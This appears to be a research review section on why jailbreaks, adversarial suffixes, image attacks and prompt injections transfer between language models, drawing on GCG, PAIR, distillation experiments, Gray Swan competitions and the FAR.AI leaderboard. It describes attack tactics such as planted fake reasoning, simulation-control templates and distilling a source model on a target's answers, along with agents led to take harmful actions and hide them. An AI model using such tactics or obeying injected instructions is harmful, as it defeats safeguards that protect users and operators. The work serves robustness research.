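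Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. The more requests a suffix worked on, the more it dominated the last few tokens before the reply. Blocking information from the suffix to those tokens consistently made the attack fail. This dominance could be how a suffix weakens the refusal direction, since it leaves little of the harmful request in the model's representation just before the reply.

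### Measuring the effect of a suffix

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether such changes predict transfer. They used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they made 100 suffixes on each model by restarting GCG with different random choices. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with its judgements on 98.65% of 2,000 sampled replies.

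They calculated three quantities. With a for the representation of the bare request and a′ for the request with a suffix, these are:

- **Refusal connectivity:** a · r
- **Suffix push:** a · r − a′ · r
- **Orthogonal shift:** ‖(a′ − proj(a′)) − (a − proj(a))‖

The dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The projection, proj(a) = (a · r / ‖r‖²) r, is the part of a that lies along the refusal direction r. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly a request activates the refusal direction before any attack. The push measures how much the suffix reduces that activation, and the orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the representation perpendicular to the refusal direction.

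Suppose, for simplicity, that each representation has only two numbers, and that harmful requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A harmful request at (4, 3) has a refusal connectivity of 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, compared with 32 for the average harmful request and 7 for the average harmless one.

One suffix moves the request to (2, 2) and lowers its score from 24 to 14, so the push is 10. The movement is (−2, −1), of which (−1.2, −1.6) lies along the refusal direction. The remainder, (−0.8, 0.6), has length 1, which is the orthogonal shift. Another suffix moves the request to (0, 6), where the score is still 24. Its push is 0 and its orthogonal shift is 5, so it changes the representation a lot without reducing the component along the refusal direction.

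The result also depends on the starting point. A second harmful request at (2, 3) has a connectivity of only 18, and a push of 10 would bring it down to 8, almost the harmless average.

### What predicts success on other requests

Ball and colleagues fitted one statistical model to each language model's results, using all three quantities. The coefficients below show how much the log-odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a coefficient of 3 by about 20.

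| Quantity | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, and its sign differed between models. When Ball and colleagues tested each quantity alone, refusal connectivity was significant only for Vicuna. This may be because requests with high connectivity also allow a larger push, which hides the effect of connectivity unless the analysis accounts for both.

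The effect of suffix push is partly expected, because the refusal direction was chosen for its power to control refusals. Measuring the push requires running the model on the request with the suffix attached, so it helps explain why a suffix worked but cannot be used to predict from the source model alone whether one will work.

The similarity of two requests can be measured before any attack, but it only weakly predicts how well a suffix made for one will work on the other. Similarity had a statistically significant effect on all four models, but with 990,000 combinations even small effects can be significant. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and almost none for Vicuna.

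### Transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between only two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Suffixes transferred more often from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than the other way. The predictors of transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen were similar to those within Qwen, with coefficients of 1.34 for suffix push, −1.26 for refusal connectivity and 0.53 for orthogonal shift. No predictor was significant for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

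The asymmetry may arise because a suffix strong enough to break a resistant model is more powerful. It may instead mostly reflect how vulnerable the target is, since Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 the hardest. Comparing the Llama suffixes with random ones of the same length on Qwen would help separate these explanations.

Qwen's vulnerability also complicates Meade and colleagues' distinction between types of safety training. Suffixes worked across more requests on Qwen2.5 than on Vicuna, even though only Qwen2.5 had gone through preference optimisation. Preference optimisation evidently does not guarantee resistance, and its effect may depend on the data and how thoroughly the developer applies it.

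### Attempts to change the transfer rate

Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these quantities changes the success rate. They had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and compared the changes in refusal connectivity with the changes in attack success. The correlations had the expected sign but were weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

A second experiment, on Llama 3.2, changed the GCG loss to reward suffixes with a larger push. At the best of six settings, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations (1.4% to 2.1%). Rewarding a larger orthogonal shift raised them from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. In both cases, the strongest settings had less success than ordinary GCG. The gains support a causal role for both quantities, but success rates remained very low, and the experiment tested transfer between requests, not between models.

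### Small and mostly older models

The four models have between 1 and 13 billion weights, and all date from 2023 or 2024. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion weights, but cautioned that larger or proprietary models might differ. The three quantities explained much less of the variation for Llama 3.2 than for the others, so they may not explain it equally well even among small models.

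Outsiders cannot measure how much a suffix affects the refusal direction in a closed model. The near-zero success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could mean that suffixes from Qwen barely affect that direction, or they could result from training against such text or from filters around the model. Hofer and colleagues' attacks may not have depended on refusal, since many of the actions they tried to trigger, such as sending an email, would be harmless if the user had asked for them.

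## How similarity between models' internal representations affects transfer

In 2024, two research groups optimised pictures to jailbreak one vision-language model (VLM), a model that accepts both pictures and text, and found that the pictures mostly failed on other VLMs. Transfer had seemed likely because adversarial images often fool classifiers other than the one they were made for, and some text jailbreaks work on several language models. Attempts to explain the failure have focused on whether two models represent the same input in the same way.

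### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Most of the VLMs in these experiments have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. An attacker who has the weights can optimise the pixels through all three parts until the language model answers harmful requests.

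In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs that combined different vision encoders, language models and training data. They optimised each image to make harmful answers more likely across a set of requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the replies were. They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its source model within 500 gradient steps, but none of the images transferred to any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

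Optimising on several source models at once can improve transfer, so Schaeffer and colleagues also made images for three groups of eight VLMs. Each image broke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. The researchers suggest that images may vary in so many ways that a search can find a way to break each of the eight models separately, without finding a weakness they share. There are roughly 10^100 possible suffixes of the length used in text attacks, but about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size used in the study.

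Partial transfer appeared only between near-copies. In one test, the source and targets started from the same weights in all three parts, and the targets were trained on the source's data plus some more. The image raised the targets' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. In another test, the target was the source model after further training on the same data. The image worked less well the longer this training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

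Images did not always transfer between models that started from identical weights. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image made for a model trained in one stage did not transfer to an otherwise identical model trained in two. The extra stage leaves the language model unchanged, so its only effect is that joint training begins with a different projector. This suggests that transfer depends on how image information enters the language model.

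When eight near-copies were the source models, scores on the target came close to the maximum, except when the target was the two-stage model. An outside attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked a different design, Meta's Chameleon models, which convert pictures into tokens and process them alongside text tokens. The optimised images drew out harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. However, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that these images did not transfer between Chameleon models either.

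### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its representation of the input. They illustrate this with two simple networks that always give the same output. The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and combines these using a list of weights w:

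f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network stores the same information differently. An invertible matrix Q⁻¹ mixes the numbers in the representation, and the weights change to Qᵀw, which exactly undoes the mixing:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

Suppose an attacker changes the input x by δ. The two networks agree on every input, so f̃(x + δ) = f(x + δ). Every input attack on the first network therefore has the same effect on the second.

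If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output becomes:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ)

Its output therefore changes by w · (Qδ), which generally differs from w · δ.

For example, one network might represent an input as (2, 5) and have weights (1, 0), so its output is 2. A second network might store the same numbers in the opposite order, as (5, 2), with weights (0, 1), and also output 2. Adding 1 to the first number in each representation raises the first network's output to 3 but leaves the second's at 2, because the second network's weight on that number is 0.

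To estimate how much of an attack would carry over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The most effective change of a given size points along w. The ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is then:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw. The ratio averages zero because the change is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, the length of the representations in Llama-2-7B, this is √(2/12,868), or about 0.012. A change that shifts the first network's output by 100 units would typically shift the second's by about 1.2, in either direction. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion.

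The calculation shows that an attack on one model's representations can fail on another model that behaves identically. It is less useful for explaining why input attacks transfer between real models, because it assumes that the two networks compute the same function. Real models only do so approximately, and they may disagree most on the strange inputs that attackers use. Their representations also don't differ by purely random rotations, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

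### Tests on classifiers and language models

A test on real networks used ten copies of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Each attack was a single pattern of changes, found using one copy (the source), that would make a network assign 20 images from one class to another chosen class. Patterns added to the pixels worked on other copies about as often as on the source, or slightly less often. Patterns added to the network's internal representations worked on the source but much less often on other copies. Of these, patterns added at the first layer tested transferred best, perhaps because the copies' representations had not yet diverged much. Allowing larger changes strengthened the attack on the source but did not improve transfer.

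These networks share a design and training data, so this is an easy test for input attacks. The permitted pixel changes also seem to have been large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about four times the limit in Wang and colleagues' benchmark of image attacks.

Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts to test transfer between language models. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of embeddings that an attacker optimises directly, and these need not match any real token. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 embeddings on eight models, then inserted them into other models with embeddings of the same length. The soft prompts almost always failed on those other models.

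This evidence is weaker than the classifier results. The optimisation was unstable, and five attempts on the same source model could produce attacks of very different strength. The comparison with text attacks relies on Zou and colleagues' results for optimised suffixes, which come from other models. Later researchers could only partly reproduce those results.

The soft prompts did transfer between versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at intervals, which gave 13 versions including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on other versions as on the version they were trained on. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

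Whether a text jailbreak will transfer from a parent model to its fine-tuned descendants is fairly predictable. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes classifiers that predict this from the parent model's representation of the jailbreak. For descendants of Llama-2-7B-chat, classifiers using representations from about the 15th layer onward were right roughly 75% of the time or more, even for a descendant excluded from their training.

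### Why pictures may behave like representation attacks

Gupta and colleagues argue that although a picture is an input, it affects the language model more like a direct change to its representations, so the theory doesn't predict that image jailbreaks will transfer. According to a later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, text reaches models through a shared set of discrete symbols, while each VLM has its own projector for images. The same change to a picture therefore pushes different language models' representations in unrelated directions.

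Gupta and colleagues tested whether text attacks transfer where image attacks had failed, using 16 VLMs from Prismatic, the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. They optimised text suffixes on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14, without an image. Success rates on these targets ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the source and target had the same language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. Text attacks were therefore unreliable, but image attacks had failed even between VLMs with the same language model.

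Another experiment bypassed the vision encoder and projector and directly optimised the numbers that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle to transfer. A real attacker would still need an image that produces suitable numbers in each target model, so these were not working image jailbreaks.

The explanation is incomplete. Chameleon models, which the experiments did not include, have no separate projector of this kind, yet Gupta and colleagues suggest that they also represent images in dissimilar ways. Adversarial images often transfer between ordinary image classifiers even though these also turn pixels into model-specific numbers, so a model-specific encoding is not enough to prevent transfer. The whole path from pixels to output must also respond differently in the two models, and differences between projectors are one likely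 reason it does in VLMs.

### Measuring similarity by nearest neighbours

Text jailbreaks don't pass through the projector, but they still transfer better between some models than others. Angell and colleagues examined whether similarity in how models represent harmless text explains this. They studied 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights, and applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attack inputs.

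Different models can have representations of different lengths, so they often can't be compared number by number. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts have similar representations within each model. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the representation of the last token about 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts with the closest representations. They calculated the similarity of two models as the number of neighbour links that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either.

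If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their lists contain 150 distinct neighbours per prompt, 50 of them shared, so the similarity is about 0.33. Random lists would share about one neighbour in 100, for a similarity of 0.005. The researchers rarely saw values above 0.5 between different models.

They compared this similarity with how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They measured prediction as the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not predict success on the target, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. They calculated this for all 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions for each pair.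 No highly similar pair had a low value, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) described the overall relationship as a loose correlation.

The measure is based on how jailbreaks rank, so it can be high even when few of them succeed on the target. The researchers chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably inflates the correlation. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are Llama models and two are Qwen models. Models from the same family often share training data and safety methods as well as similar representations, so family membership could explain part of the relationship.

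The ICLR 2026 version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds a comparison of attack types. Persona-style jailbreaks, which use ordinary language, transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. According to the paper, this is because natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. A simpler possibility is that some target models cannot decode the cipher. In the talk, Angell gave the example of a request without vowels, which a model might misunderstand and answer uselessly.

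### Two kinds of similarity

The two research programmes measure different things. Rotating all of a model's representations changes their coordinates but not the distances between prompts, so each prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours. Two networks that differ only by a random rotation therefore have the maximum nearest-neighbour similarity of 1, but an attack on one network's representations transfers to the other with only about 1% of its strength.

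An attack on representations transfers only if the same activation values mean the same thing in both models, at least along the direction the attack uses. This is usually true of fine-tuned versions of one model but rarely of models developed independently. A text jailbreak doesn't require this, because each model encodes the text itself. Both models only have to respond to the text in the same harmful way. They are more likely to do so if they represent the same inputs as close together, but this isn't guaranteed, and dissimilar models can still share a jailbreak.

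The distinction also matters for predictions about future models. The nearest-neighbour measure comes from research on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the proposal that models trained on different data converge on similar representations. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this convergence might eventually allow a single representation attack to work on many models. If models agreed more about neighbours, text jailbreaks would be more likely to transfer, but that agreement would not by itself align the models' internal numbers.

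### Raising similarity through distillation

Since the correlation could reflect shared family history, Angell and colleagues tried to change similarity directly through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. The student is the source model on which an attacker develops jailbreaks, and the teacher is the eventual target. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, since fine-tuning on harmless data alone can destroy a model's safety training.

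In each of the three teacher–student pairs, the teacher and student came from different families. Similarity rose most when Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, from 0.28 to 0.42, which is equivalent to an increase from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distillation within one family hardly changed similarity.

The researchers then took the jailbreaks from their fixed collection that worked well on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation for all three pairs. The teacher and the jailbreaks had not changed, so the average rose because distillation had made success on the student a better predictor of success on the teacher.

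A second test used new suffixes optimised on each student. Suffixes made on the distilled students transferred better than those made on the originals. According to Angell, the gain was marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% for the next and larger still for the biggest. Student size may explain these differences, but the three pairs also differed in several other ways.

### What distillation changes besides similarity

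The experiments show that an attacker can make a source model more useful by training it on a target's harmless answers. They do not establish that similar representations are the reason, because this training may also make the source model behave more like the target.

Angell described one such case. A well-known role-play jailbreak was very strong on Qwen2.5-7B but weak on Llama-3.1-8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became much more resistant to it, although none of the training examples included the attack. When asked whether Qwen had learned this resistance from Llama or gained it as a side effect of fine-tuning, Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell.

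A student model can also become less safe by training on a teacher's harmless answers. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in a teacher and trained a student on its answers to harmless prompts. A control student was trained on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts. On a set of 100 harmful requests, suppression raised the share that a Llama 2 teacher answered from 1% to 94%. Its student answered 25% and the control answered 2%, so about a quarter of the change carried over. With a Qwen2.5 teacher at the strongest setting, 61% of the change carried over.

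In those experiments, each student started from the same model as its teacher, and Konig and colleagues caution that the effect may not occur between models with different bases. It therefore cannot be assumed to explain the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Copying safety behaviour between families can also make models less safe, as happened when Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*).

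A general loss of safety in the students probably does not explain the improved transfer in the fixed collection, because the vulnerabilities of a student that was vulnerable to everything would not help to pick out the jailbreaks that work on the teacher. A more specific change in the student's behaviour could explain it. The timing is compatible with this, since similarity rose sharply and then levelled off early in training, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer.

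A listener at the talk raised the more basic objection that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible. Two models can therefore represent harmless prompts very similarly and still differ greatly in how vulnerable they are.

A stronger experiment would train copies of one student on answers from several teachers, then test each copy's jailbreaks on all the teachers. If similarity drives transfer, transfer should improve most for the teachers whose representations the copy has moved towards, including any it did not train on. If copied behaviour drives it, transfer should improve most for the teachers whose refusal habits the copy has acquired, even where similarity has barely changed.

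## Plain-language jailbreaks and prompt injections across developers

Unlike GCG suffixes, many jailbreaks and prompt injections consist of ordinary sentences. An attacker might claim false authority, ask the model to play a character, or present a harmful request as a step in a harmless task.

A plain-language attack may transfer between models better than a string of odd tokens because it depends on what the text means. Developers train chat models for much the same purposes, so almost any chat model can follow a story, continue a document or obey text that looks like an instruction. If a cover story makes a harmful request seem legitimate to one model, it may do the same with another, even when the two models' internal numbers are unrelated. This would fit Angell and colleagues' finding that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers.

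Developers can also use the meaning of a plain-language attack to defend against it. After seeing a role-play jailbreak, a developer can train the next model to refuse requests framed that way, whatever the exact words, and can add filters that look for harmful content in the replies. Plain-language attacks should therefore transfer well between models with similar defences, but poorly to a model whose developer has prepared for them.

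### PAIR and suffix attacks in 2023

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of how well plain-language jailbreaks and GCG suffixes transfer between models. In its method, PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak in ordinary language, sends it to the target, and uses the reply and a judge's score to try again, with at most 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues sent the prompts that had worked on Vicuna unchanged to other models, and did the same with GCG suffixes. The table gives the share that worked on each target.

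| Attack developed on Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 | Claude Instant 1.2 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 52% | 27% | 25% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAIR's readable prompts transferred much better than GCG's suffixes to GPT-4 and Gemini, and slightly worse to GPT-3.5. Almost nothing from either method worked on Llama 2 or Claude. Chao and colleagues credit PAIR's transfer largely to its prompts being readable, but their comparison put GCG at a disadvantage. They optimised each suffix for one request on one model, whereas Zou and colleagues had used many requests and several models to improve transfer. The two rows also cover different sets of requests, because PAIR had broken Vicuna on 88 of 100 requests and GCG on only 56.

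Reusing PAIR's prompts was also less effective than running PAIR again. If 27% of the 88 Vicuna prompts work on GPT-4, reuse succeeds on about 24 requests, while a new run against GPT-4 succeeded on 48.

### Thirteen attack methods compared

The broadest comparison of methods is the 2026 review by Xu and colleagues, who tested 13 of them. They first ran each method afresh on ten models and measured how evenly its success was spread. If αᵢ is the method's success rate on model i, their concentration index is:

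C = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

With ten models, C is 0.1 if the method works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. Dividing 1 by C gives roughly the number of models on which the method is effective. LLM-Adaptive, for example, succeeded on at least 91% of attempts against six models and at most 5% against the other four. Its C is 0.16, which corresponds to about six models. ActorBreaker, which leads the model towards the harmful request over several turns, succeeded between 25% and 80% of the time on every model. Its C is 0.11, which corresponds to about nine models.

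The index does not account for attack strength, so an attack that worked 1% of the time on every model would get a perfect 0.1. It also measures how widely a method works when someone reruns it, not whether its finished prompts transfer.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues developed attack prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two small open models, then tried the finished prompts on three other open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The table shows nine of the 13 methods.

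| Method | How it works | Average success on targets |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Combines a written prompt with optimised tokens | 43% |
| PAP | Uses techniques of human persuasion | 36% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and embeds it in a harmless-looking task | 32% |
| ActorBreaker | Works up to the request over several turns | 31% |
| PAIR | Revises the prompt after each refusal | 28% |
| Flip | Reorders the text | 23% |
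| GPTFuzzer | Mutates complete, ready-made jailbreak prompts | 8% |
| BON | Makes many small random changes to the text | 4% |
| CipherChat | Writes the request in a cipher | 4% |

Methods that work through meaning fill most of the upper half of the ranking, and two that only disguise the text are at the bottom. But the best method relies partly on optimised tokens, and Flip did fairly well by rearranging text. GPTFuzzer starts from plain-language prompts but transferred poorly, perhaps because developers had already trained newer models to resist well-known prompts.

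For some methods, including PAIR and Flip, the average ratio of success on the target model to success on the source model was above 1. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source model is more capable or better defended than the target. A prompt written to get past a strong model may fail on that model but still work on a weaker one.

The experiment tested transfer only to three fairly weak open models, each with at most 27 billion parameters. The 43% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often the same prompts would work on a leading commercial model.

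### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Public competitions provide many more attacks, written by people and aimed at commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 on a platform belonging to Gray Swan, an AI security company. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded.

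Each of the 44 scenarios gave the model simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, the model was a medical clerk that could look up any patient's records but could not reveal them to other patients. Participants could attack the model directly in the chat or, in some scenarios, plant instructions in material it would read. Planted instructions succeeded in 27% of sessions and direct attacks in 6%.

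After the competition, the organisers chose up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and scenario, about 4,700 in all, and tested them on 19 models. Attacks that had broken robust models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred best. Weaker models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. Models from the same developer tended to fail on the same attacks.

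The collection also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had been in the competition. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly every scenario when tested with ten. A tester with a set of old attacks therefore does not need any particular one to transfer.

Most attacks were specific to one scenario and one model, but some were templates in which the attacker only had to change the goal. One template worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on each of Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R.

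### Prompt injections that broke the strongest model

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition on the same platform. Every attack was a prompt injection hidden in an email, a code file, a web page or similar material. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in most of the 41 scenarios, leave no sign of this in the model's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

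The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked against.

| Model the attacks had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (source) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
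| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack's success depended just as much on the target model. Across the whole collection, 53% of attacks worked on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while weak models also fall for simpler tricks that do not work on other models. This is plausible, but the evidence from Opus is limited. Only 44 attacks in the collection came from Opus, and participants broke it in just 13 of 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition. Those may be the scenarios in which every model is easiest to attack. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would show how much of the pattern remains.

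The source model is also less clearly defined here than in a laboratory. Participants could refine an attack on a weak model and then use it on Opus, in which case its success on the weak model would hardly count as transfer from Opus. Chance also affects the results, since attacks sometimes failed even when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally broken.

### Tactics that carry over between models and settings

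Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts into 27 tactics. One of them, planting fake reasoning that the model may treat as its own, was among the three most successful against OpenAI's models, against Claude models and against the open models as a group. It had also been common in the 2025 competition.

Tactics carried over less well between kinds of work. The researchers listed the three most successful tactics in each of three settings (using software tools, coding, and operating a computer through its screen), and only one tactic appeared on more than one list. The attackers' goals differed between these settings, so a tactic that works for inserting bad code may be of little use for changing a booking.

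In the most widely successful template, a participant told the model that it was inside a simulation with special controls. That participant wrote all 63 nearly identical versions in the collection, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One good idea can therefore work across many models and scenarios, but a tactic's popularity in such data may reflect the habits of a few skilled people. Participants could also switch freely between models and scenarios, so the success rates for tactics do not come from equal tests.

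### One set of jailbreaks against four leading models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, reports a more controlled test. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These include 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, along with additions such as personas, text encodings and follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested every model on the same 1,500 combinations, of which 1,000 were random and 500 were put together by an experienced red-teamer.

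They tested each combination on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and about cyberattacks. To save money, they began with eight requests per domain and dropped combinations that failed on more than half. They tested the rest on 24 more requests and finally on the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

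| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cheapest domain was cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, at $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All these costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

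The expert red-teamer's choices show that knowledge of tactics can transfer. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, but 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random combinations. Random and expert combinations did best on the same models and in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently. Some techniques raised the success rate in every domain on both vulnerable models, while others helped in some cases and hurt in others.

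The same knowledge led to no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but a combination that works universally may still exist. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, the full space would contain more than 300,000 working attacks, yet a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The automatic judges could also have missed some, since they overlooked 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample.

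Timm and colleagues usually rewrote the public prompts because they expected developers to have blocked the well-known wording. They assumed that the mechanism behind a prompt is what transfers, but the results do not measure how much the rewriting helped. The team also left out every method that adjusts an attack to the target's replies, such as PAIR, because running such searches at this scale would have cost too much.

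### What defensive effort does to transfer

Models also differ in how long experts need to break them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a public attack they already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which let a user carry out a harmful process over many exchanges, and had found one for every model they had tried.

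Davies called time a rough measure, and it depends on who is attacking. Still, the increase of about 40-fold shows that defences can limit transfer. The team needed only an attack from elsewhere for the first model, but had to do most of a day's work for the second.

Safeguards do not protect a model evenly against all harmful requests. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes such gaps more to targeted investment, such as in separate classifiers that check conversations, than to models becoming smarter. In data from a competition with Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

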